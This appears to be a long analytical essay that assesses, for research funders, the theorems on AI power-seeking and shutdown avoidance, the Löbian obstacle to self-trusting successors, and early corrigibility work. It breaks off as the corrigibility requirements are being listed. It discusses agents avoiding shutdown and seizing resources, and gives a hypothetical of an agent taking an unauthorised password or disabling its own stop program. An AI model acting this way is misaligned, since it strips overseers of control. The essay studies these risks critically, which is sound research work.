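The theorems also require a symmetry. One set of end states contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. If we swap "off" with "kitchen", the only end state on the robot's left becomes one of the two on its right. The library is left over, so going right offers strictly more options.

Now give the three end states rewards of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do this, and the robot cares only about its long-run average:

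| Off | Kitchen | Library | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six. Whenever "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of "kitchen" gives a reward function that favours going right, and swapping it with that of "library" gives another. Turner and colleagues call the full set of permutations of a reward function its orbit. Their main theorem is that, if the symmetry holds and the agent maximises average reward, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller one. A further condition keeps the remaining end states separate from these two sets. The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which represent an observer's uncertainty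 about which one the agent will have. The orbit of a distribution consists of the versions of it produced by relabelling the states in every possible way.

"Most" in the abstract is a little stronger than the formal definition, which allows ties and so requires only that the larger set's count is at least as high as the smaller set's. When the larger set includes an extra option that could be the best choice, its count is strictly higher for at least some reward functions, as in the robot example.

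A separate result covers every discount rate, but it requires the two branches to match step for step. Turner and colleagues admit that this requirement is hard to satisfy. Even the robot in the hallway doesn't meet it, because going right takes an extra step in the passage.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem in a larger environment, the video game Pac-Man with its maze and ghosts but without its usual score. If a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man on the left, going right is optimal under most reward functions, because he can reach thousands of outcomes if he lives and only one if he dies. Models of this kind often represent shutdown, like death, as a single state with no exit. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

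The table below compares the assumptions with their counterparts in an AI agent that companies might build from a large neural network.

| Assumption of the 2021 theorem | Counterpart in a trained agent | What survives if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy is optimal for some reward function. | Training adjusts a network towards behaviour that scored well. The result is rarely optimal and may not aim at reward. | A similar theorem, if changing the rewards in training would redirect the agent. |
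| The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in. | The agent sees some text, files and images from a world it mostly cannot see. | The counting idea, though applying it becomes much harder. |
| The larger set of end states contains an exact copy of the smaller. | Real environments are irregular, and matches are approximate. | An informal expectation that having more options usually helps. |
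| Every permutation of the rewards counts once. | Developers choose some rewards far more often than others. | The theorem, but no forecast. |
| Shutdown is one state and the alternatives are many. | The person who writes the model decides how finely to divide the world. | The theorem, but a different division can reverse the count. |

### Training does not pick permutations evenly

The count of four in six gives a probability of two thirds only if training is equally likely to produce each of the six reward functions, and no developer chooses rewards that way. Suppose a company makes "off" the state with the highest reward in 90% of its training runs. The two permutations that favour going left then have a probability of 45% each, and the other four have 2.5% each. The theorem remains true, because going right is still best in four of the six permutations, but the robot will go right only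 10% of the time rather than two thirds of the time.

Stating the theorem for distributions does not remove the problem. The orbit of the company's distribution has three members, because relabelling the states gives two more distributions, one that usually favours the kitchen and one that usually favours the library. Going right is more likely to be optimal under those two, as the theorem requires, but not under the distribution the company is using.

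Turner and colleagues saw this difficulty. They explain in a footnote that their "most" gives each permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is an informal claim about engineering, and the theorem does not support it.

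Uneven selection could also lead to more power-seeking than the count implies. A robot that earns points for clean floors cannot earn them while it is off, and many commercially useful tasks are like this. If the company only rewards work that the robot has to be on to do, "off" never gets the highest reward and the robot goes right every time. The tasks that companies train for are therefore a better argument for expecting AI to seek power than the number of permutations is.

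### What the 2022 theorem relaxed

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any procedure that takes an adjustable input, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation reverses its preference whenever it favours A. Pairing each input that favours A with its permuted version shows that at least as many inputs in each orbit favour B as favour A. If *n* permutations work and never produce the same input, at least *n* times as many inputs favour B as favour A. For the robot, swapping "off" with either room works, so *n* is 2 and the theorem gives the same ratio of four to two as the table.

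Many procedures meet this condition, including an agent that maximises reward, an agent that picks an outcome at random, and a simple learner that tries different actions and then repeats the one that seemed best. An agent that makes the same choice whatever its input does not meet it.

Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room. It is not retargetable, because changing the rewards can't make it go anywhere else. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If it learns to stay in the first room, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, so swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training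 methods are generally more retargetable. This seems plausible, since developers want to train agents for many different tasks.

However, the forecast depends on what the permutation rearranges. The agent has five possible first moves, including climbing down a ladder. If training can direct it towards any first move, most inputs will make it do something other than climb down, because there are four alternatives. But suppose training can direct the agent towards different long-term outcomes, and the agent will die unless it climbs down. Most inputs will then make it climb down, because nearly all of those outcomes require it to be alive. The same theorem supports both forecasts, so choosing between them requires knowing what training controls.

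The 2022 theorem still counts every permutation equally. It also requires that the procedure could receive the permuted inputs, which is a restriction if developers would never use some of them. Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from the theorem to advanced AI as speculation. They suggest that a highly trained agent may pursue internally represented goals, and that different reward settings would give it different goals. They do not see how to apply their theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent observes only in part, which is roughly the situation of an AI agent working on the internet. They say their results give no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, if its decision-making is not retargetable, or if training can redirect only its individual actions.

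### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since rejected the framing of the 2021 paper, which used optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that this misunderstands training. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise it, reward changes a network's parameters and so affects how it will behave in new situations, but does not ensure that it will try to obtain reward there. A robot trained on clean floors might learn a fixed sweeping routine and follow it in a new building even where the routine leaves dirt behind. Turner thinks that the 2021 paper makes this mistake badly and the 2022 paper to a lesser extent, and he has added disclaimers to the 2021 paper.

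Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He is still proud of the 2021 paper within its scope, and he thinks the 2022 paper has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training. He also considers the 2022 results informative about agents that decide based on outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. But he was reluctant to publicise the 2022 paper because he had come to think that common worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided, and he feared that the paper would reinforce them.

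A funder should take Turner's criticism seriously, because authors rarely criticise their own best-known framing. But it concerns the first row of the table, the assumption that trained agents are optimal, and the 2022 theorem partly answers it. The equal weighting of permutations is a separate weakness that affects both theorems.

### Thorstad's challenges

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the theorems give little support to the claim that AI threatens humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher, first separates several meanings of instrumental convergence. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for existential risk needs an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their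 success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and raises five challenges to deriving it from the theorems.

One objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems prove something other than what they are cited to support. Thorstad is right about this. The 2021 result concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the paper only conjectures, without arguing at length, that agents will also take resources from others. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents, and warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The objection therefore applies to how people use the theorem, not to the theorem itself.

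The wise fool problem is that the models describe an agent that is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it should not. Thorstad thinks reinforcement learning is too crude a model for a superintelligence because it captures only a small part of human cognition. This is less convincing, because a Markov decision process describes the problem an agent faces and doesn't limit how cleverly the agent reasons about it, so an optimal policy can be extremely sophisticated. The objection is stronger against the assumption that a trained agent's motives match a list of rewards for states. Turner himself makes a similar complaint.

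Thorstad's designer-neutrality challenge is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI. He finds the same gap in an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent takes resources from any region it cares little about whenever it can use them better elsewhere. But someone, presumably its designers, has to set how much it cares about each region. If they make it care a lot about the human region, it brings resources in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected even such an agent to arrange the region in ways that people would dislike, because human preferences are complicated. That claim is about how hard it is to specify human values, and Thorstad is right that their theorems do not establish it.

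He similarly objects that many of the models describe amoral agents, which have no moral understanding or motivation. Most permutations of the true moral values of helping, insulting, mugging and murdering an old lady would rank another act above helping her, but this gives us no reason to expect a minimally decent agent to harm her.

The remaining challenge, threat durability, is the most damaging to the theorem as a source of forecasts. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, each of which might correspond to counting a different number of sheep. If Dreamland has 98 places to settle and the rest of the world has two, the count favours Dreamland by 49 to 1. Anyone who trusts the count should conclude that developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Objecting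 that a sensible agent would see no important difference between counting 41 sheep and counting 42 means giving up the assumption that made the single "off" state look so unattractive.

A defender could answer that the count should include only differences that training might reward. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in Montezuma's Revenge by swapping the values of a few items instead of the rewards of every possible screen. No developer rewards agents for particular numbers of sheep, so on this approach Dreamland would shrink to something like a single state. This is a good answer, but it makes the count depend on facts about training that somebody has to find out.

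Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps premise shifting and threat durability, and concentrates much of the rest in a new objection that he calls the motivational inertness of involution. (An involution is a permutation that swaps pairs and leaves everything else alone.) Agents act on the values they have, and not on permutations of them. Permutations could matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with them instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but he does not think that he could easily have become one, and listing more crimes he might have committed would not make it any likelier. (In both papers his formula for "most" requires strictly more permutations on one side, although his wording, like the original definition, says "at least as many". His argument does not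 depend on the difference.)

The 2026 paper also argues that language models understand instructions too well to make the mistakes that simple game-playing agents make. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task when nobody asks it about its plan.

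The main disagreement is therefore about how training selects an agent's values. If training reliably produces decent values, the number of permutations that would favour seizing power does not matter. If training does not, the cause will be some feature of training that neither theorem models, such as a reward that measures the wrong thing or a goal that generalises badly to new situations.

### A more favourable analysis

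*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis against Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. Gallow had argued that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power is not one of them. Tarsney agrees with both philosophers that no satisfactory general proof existed, and tries to supply one.

Tarsney drops the rewards at each step and uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function is unknown, so he models it as randomly generated. He assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it, that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range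 of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

His results depend on how much wider the range is:

- If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, a random agent chooses it with probability 1 and will run some risk to get it.
- If one position is wider only after we relabel the outcomes, as in the 2021 theorem, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.
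- If it extends the relabelled range in every direction, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. A second position lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and hates the third prefers the first position, with an expected utility of 1 against 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, with 3/5 against 1/2. We cannot say which position offers the more useful kind of power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

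This limits what the theorem can predict in ordinary situations, where nearly every choice opens some options and closes others. The limitation matters less for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about a single AI with vastly superior abilities than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. He also notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza together would agree to whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

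Tarsney's paper is a good reply to anyone who doubts that power is useful for most goals. It does not answer the objection about uneven selection, because it openly assumes that every permutation is equally likely. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI agents as anything like random, and that real agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Thorstad's 2026 paper does not cite Tarsney's analysis, so it leaves the positive results unanswered.

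### What observed behaviour can show

Suppose an AI agent from 2025 or 2026, while working on a coding task, takes a password nobody gave it or edits the program that would have stopped it. This behaviour is evidence that capable AI agents seek power. A funder might think it had a 60% chance of appearing if capable agents commonly seek power and a 20% chance if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a credence of 50% to 75%.

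The same behaviour may not be evidence for the theorem's explanation. Training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that the agent learned to get round any obstacle, or the agent may be imitating stories about machines that refuse to switch off. A third possibility is the 2021 paper's explanation, that developers could have rewarded many different outcomes, most of which would also have required extra access. If all three explanations make the behaviour about equally likely, observing it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

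Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training many copies of an agent in the same environment, assigning the rewards to different outcomes in each copy, and measuring how many copies keep their options open. They could then add more outcomes behind one of the choices. If the number of outcomes is a good guide, the share of agents that make this choice should rise from two thirds with two outcomes behind it to nine tenths with nine. To test the Dreamland objection, they could split one outcome into many that differ only trivially and see whether the agents behave differently. Even a clear success would show only what happens when researchers spread rewards evenly, so they would have to study separately which rewards developers use.

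### What a funder could credit, then and now

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, supported Turner. In 2021 a funder in its position could reasonably have credited the paper with a useful definition of power and with some results that were not obvious, such as the case in which seeking power is a detour. It could also have concluded that the paper answered the objection that a machine without human instincts would have no reason to avoid being switched off. The robot in the hallway has no such instincts, and most reward functions still give it a reason to avoid switching off. Sceptics who relied mainly on that objection had reason to change their minds considerably, while people who already accepted that it is hard to achieve anything while switched off had much less reason to.

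The paper deserved very little weight as an estimate of how likely real AI systems are to seek power. Such an estimate would have needed evidence that training picks permutations almost evenly, and the paper offered none. A funder could have learned this in 2021 without following the proofs, because the paper mentioned the equal weighting in a footnote and again in its discussion.

There is now better evidence that the agenda was productive. The 2021 paper asked whether having more permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency, and called for work on agents that are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli made progress on both within about a year. Tarsney then extended the idea to decision theory and found some of its limits. The theorems' connection to trained systems has improved much less. The 2022 theorem relaxes the assumption of optimality but does not establish which goals training will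 produce, and Turner's and Thorstad's criticisms have made it clearer how much depends on that. A funder considering this line of work should prioritize theorems that model how training selects an agent's goals, or the experiment with permuted rewards, and should expect to learn little from another theorem that counts every permutation equally.

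## Judging an obstacle proved in formal logic: the Löbian obstacle

The dispute over the power-seeking theorems is mostly about how training selects an agent's goals. The doubtful assumption behind the Löbian obstacle, that agents act only on formal proofs, is easier to spot. Even the people who study the obstacle don't expect real AI systems to work that way. MIRI's *New report* (2015) defended proof-based agents only as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

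The obstacle matters for AI systems that rewrite their own code or build other AI systems. An agent can't check a more intelligent successor by predicting each of its actions, because an agent that could do so would be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor, such as knowing that it will act only after proving that the action is safe. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) explains, with the help of the researcher Ramana Kumar, that what counts as safe depends on the values of the people the system serves, but that researchers can mostly set that question aside while they work on the technical problem.

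### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ in T", which T can itself express. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. For example, if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), then it also cannot prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in T, then it is true."

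The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then φ".

1. Suppose there is a proof of L in T. Then T can also prove that L is provable, and the two together give φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 1, this means that T proves □L → φ.
3. But L is equivalent to □L → φ, so T has just proved L.
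4. T can check that proof mechanically, so T proves □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give a proof of φ.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts can suggest a different action, but it must attach a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if the proof is invalid, the agent takes the fallback. Anyone who believes T proves only true statements can be confident that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback.

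Now suppose the agent considers installing a new version of itself with a better suggester but the same checker and the same axioms. It tries to justify the successor with the argument its designers used:

1. The successor will either take its fallback action or take an action that comes with a proof in T.
2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback.
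4. Whatever T proves about such matters is true.
5. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

The agent can establish the first three steps by reading the successor's code. Step 4 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is at least as good as the fallback", and the agent needs it for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 4 only if T already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. An agent that could take step 4 would therefore approve any action, however terrible. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, including 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1 and, from that contradiction, every other statement.

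If T is a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it presumably has no contradictions and does not prove step 4. The agent then cannot approve the successor, even if the change is obviously harmless. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It applies only to proofs the agent has not yet seen, because the agent can check any proof the successor shows it and accept the conclusion.

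Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show that simply adding more trust is dangerous. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses it. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle has to permit harmless rewrites without permitting endless delay.

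The obstacle also affected an already published design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine cannot approve a successor with the same axioms. They also argue that it cannot prove a rewrite would be better, because it cannot rule out that its own axioms are contradictory. If they are, carrying on unchanged might lead it to accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one.

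### Three levels of trust

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each agent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ extends T₁ in the same way.

| The agent uses | It can take step 4 for proofs in | Replacements left |
|---|---|---|
| T₂ | T₁ and T₀ | 2 |
| T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| T₀ | none of these systems | 0 |

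The first agent uses T₂, which contains exactly the missing step, so it can install a successor that uses T₁. That successor can install one that uses T₀. The third agent has no axiom that lets it trust proofs in T₀, so it cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. Fallenstein and Soares start at T₇, which allows seven rewrites.

Mathematicians can number levels beyond all the finite ones, but starting at one of these doesn't help, because each successor still has to use a lower level than its parent, and every such descending sequence ends after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than its parent. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is free of contradictions, which T₀ cannot prove itself. An agent meant to improve itself would therefore lose some of its ability to reason at each step.

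### Partial solutions inside logic

*Tiling agents*, a topic page about this research, calls an agent tiling if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could do this indefinitely.

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions reverses the order of trust, so that each Tₙ has axioms stating that Tₙ₊₁ can be trusted. The simplest version fails because raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a proof in T₁, which lets T₀ prove that it can itself be trusted. They therefore made the trust conditional. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory. An agent that uses ordinary arithmetic can verify this for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n*, so the earlier argument no longer works. The chain of successors is now endless,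 and the agents lose no mathematical strength. Strangely, though, T₀ proves that the condition fails for some *n*, so if the stronger theory is set theory, the agent believes that set theory is contradictory.

In 2013, Fallenstein removed the false belief with an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, though only for theorems of the form "for all times *t*, some property that a computer can check holds up to time *t*". "The AI never destroys the world" is a claim of this form. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the method to an agent that maximises discounted expected utility, provided that a computer can calculate the quantities involved.

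Parametric polymorphism, also from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, uses a single theory with an extra symbol κ for a number the agent does not know. Its new axiom is that if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ, then φ is true once κ − 1 replaces κ. If the successor proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory avoids contradiction because it is true of the ordinary numbers whatever the value of κ. The axiom has no effect when κ is 0, and if the theory is true with κ = *n*, it is also true with κ = *n* + 1. We can therefore make κ as large as we like and conclude, from outside the theory, that the agents are safe for any number of steps. It is much less clear what κ could mean to the agent.

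Probabilistic reflection replaces proof with degrees of belief. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that there is a way to assign probabilities P to sentences, including sentences about P, such that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7, and this small gap avoids the paradox. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below one half. If its probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that and so would give the sentence a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. A probability above one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. The system therefore gives it exactly one half, but cannot rule out that the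 value is slightly lower. The theorem proves that such an assignment exists without showing how to compute one. Fallenstein found in 2014 that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based agents.

### What Fallenstein and Kumar built

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements one of these ideas in software, using the copy of the logic HOL inside HOL described earlier. Kumar and other collaborators had already shown that anything provable in the inner copy is true in every model of it, that is, under every interpretation that makes its axioms true. The new software automatically builds one particular model in which an inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. If the inner statement is provable, it is true in that model, so the outer statement is true as well. The automation takes about 1,800 lines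 of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every update has to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, protecting the file is fairly simple, because engineers can verify the mechanism once. The Löbian obstacle comes up only if an update may change the mechanism.

For that case, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism. The system installs a new version only with a proof that, for every number *t*, the version stays safe through *t* updates if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, the extremely large sets mentioned earlier that the usual operations of set theory cannot build from smaller ones. For the original system to be safe through three updates, any version it installs must be safe through two, and the proof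 of that may assume two of the large sets. To conclude outside the copy that the proof is right, we have to assume three. The number of sets and the number of updates have both gone up by one, so the original system meets the same kind of condition as its successors, and the argument can continue for any number of updates. It requires nests of every finite height, which exist if there is a still larger set called a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists often study that assumption, though they cannot prove it from the standard axioms.

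According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the difficulties that the theory had not revealed arose mainly because HOL lets a single statement cover many types of object. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system or its proof checker. They planned to build toy agents inside HOL next, but the follow-on work went slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares wrote that the aim was to encourage specialists in program verification to make tools for systems that change themselves, and that nobody at MIRI intended to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

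### Would real systems meet the obstacle?

Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers of the HOL paper doubted it for somewhat different reasons. The first, who shared Christiano's scepticism, thought that reasoners who judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use would probably not have the problem. This reviewer also expected developers to train systems to reason well without understanding how they do it, which would make their reliability an empirical question. The reviewer still considered the matter unsettled because of a real gap in our understanding of how to apply proof to such systems. The second reviewer expected AI agents to reason mainly by heuristics and to use logic only where it helps. This reviewer thought that if anyone did build a theorem-proving agent, there would be easier ways around the problem, such as choosing a large number of trust levels or letting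 the agent improve only certain parts of itself.

Soares agreed with most of the first reviewer's points, including that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid analogous problems, since people more or less trust themselves. He replied to the second reviewer that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, "the approximation probably won't work too well either", and that self-reference also causes trouble outside logic. MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7".

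The argument from approximation is too strong as a general rule. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers use tools that decide this for many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest. These tools work because they drop the requirement that makes the ideal impossible, which is to decide every case. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle could similarly give up certainty. Suppose the agent in the procrastination paradox is only 99% sure that a later version will make sure the button gets pressed. If a pressed button is worth 1, waiting is worth only 0.99, so the agent presses it now.

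Fallenstein's result about probabilistic reflection is the best evidence for Soares's side, since it shows the paradox recurring in a system that uses probabilities. But that system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, so it keeps nearly all the self-trust that causes the paradox. The result doesn't show that an agent with ordinary doubts would procrastinate.

Ordinary doubts add up, however, if an agent rewrites itself many times. A 1% chance of disaster at each of 100 independent rewrites leaves only a 37% chance of getting through them all. To keep the total risk of a million rewrites below 1%, the risk of each has to be about one in 100 million. A track record cannot easily establish that, because it takes about 300 million similar rewrites without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low. A proof about the successor's code might establish it,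 and for this reason Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in some property of a future version's code.

This is a better argument for relevance than the one from approximation, but it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that someone can state the safety property as a precise claim about the code, and nobody knows how to do that for the billions of numbers that make up a large neural network. The second is that the agent is free to change the part of itself that approves changes. A developer could keep that part fixed and still let the rest become very capable, as in the simple version of the operating system. Soares wrote that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, but he gave no details. A modular approach would not help with an agent that must be able to redesign all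 of itself, but developers may not need to build one.

His answer about trust levels is more persuasive. He accepted that a large finite number of levels would work "in a sense", but MIRI was not planning to run such agents. It wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and choosing a large number does not explain that. A funder who wants understanding should accept this reply, while one who wants a safe proof-based machine could reasonably settle for a large number of levels.

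By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about strategy than about logic. Soares said the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to align highly intelligent AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. The argument that the Löbian obstacle is relevant therefore depends on whether anyone will choose to build AI whose reasoning people understand well enough to prove things about it.

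### Later work on trusting successors

Research on tiling has continued. *Tiling agents* lists posts from 2013 to November 2024, including two from 2024 by the researcher Abram Demski. Some of the newer work studies when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to keep its own way of choosing actions. The informal note *Tiling Without Omniscience* starts from a 2025 theorem with the demanding assumption that the agent in effect knows exactly which action its future self will judge best. The note allows an error of up to ε in this knowledge, measured in expected utility, and shows that the error doesn't grow through the proof. If ε is 0.01, the agent would expect to gain at most 0.01 by changing itself.

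This is useful because a theorem that fails at the slightest error would not apply to any real system. But the note states that the result does not guarantee that an agent can achieve tiling. For that, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and do so uniformly across all the changes the agent might make to itself, since what it observes later depends on which change it makes. The note does not show that a learning agent would meet this condition, and it may be the hardest part of the problem. Still, the newer theorems are closer to the critics' picture of AI than the older ones, because they replace proofs of safety with estimates of value.

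### Which result would count for most

Proving the obstacle was real progress of the kind MIRI calls deconfusion. The derivation is short once one knows Löb's theorem, but it corrected the natural assumption that an agent can trust a successor with the same axioms. Capable people could make this mistake, and the objection applies to a design Schmidhuber had published. However, a funder can credit this result only once, and further proofs of the same obstacle in slightly different logics would add little.

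Removing the obstacle inside logic takes more skill, as the constructions by Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Kumar show. For a funder who hopes engineers will build a proof-based AI from an exact specification, this is the most important of the three results, because the design cannot work without it. For anyone else, its value is limited by the probability that real systems will face the problem, and a better construction does not change that probability.

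Showing that the obstacle recurs outside logic would therefore matter most to a typical funder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will have trouble of this kind. A good experiment would detect the obstacle outside logic 60% of the time if the problem is general and 10% of the time if it is peculiar to formal proof. Detecting it would raise the funder's estimate to 40%, and not detecting it would lower the estimate to about 5%.

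Such an experiment could train a learning agent to decide whether to hand a task to another agent whose actions it cannot predict. If the obstacle carries over from formal logic, the agent should be able to approve weaker successors but not ones as strong as itself. Researchers could offer it weaker, equal and stronger successors with the same record of success and see whether it refuses the equal and stronger ones. They would then have to check that the refusals persist when the agent gets more data, because Löb's theorem concerns a limit that more evidence of the same kind would not remove.

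## Reading theorems about shutdown and correction

A designer can read an impossibility result as a list of things to give up. To use the result this way, a funder can write out every condition, even those that seem too obvious to mention, then ask which ones a designer could drop and find out what would be lost. Theorems about switching off AI systems suit this exercise because researchers have spent a decade trying to drop one condition or another, and have recently tested one of these attempts on language models.

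### The 2015 requirements

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expected programmers to state a complex goal wrongly at the first attempt. An agent with the wrong goal usually has a reason to resist correction, even if it knows what its programmers meant, because correction would make it worse at achieving the goal it has. A corrigible agent should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or switch it off, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and keep itself correctable as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

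Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. They wanted a utility function with five properties:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
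4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N, the programmers' first and possibly flawed statement of their goals.

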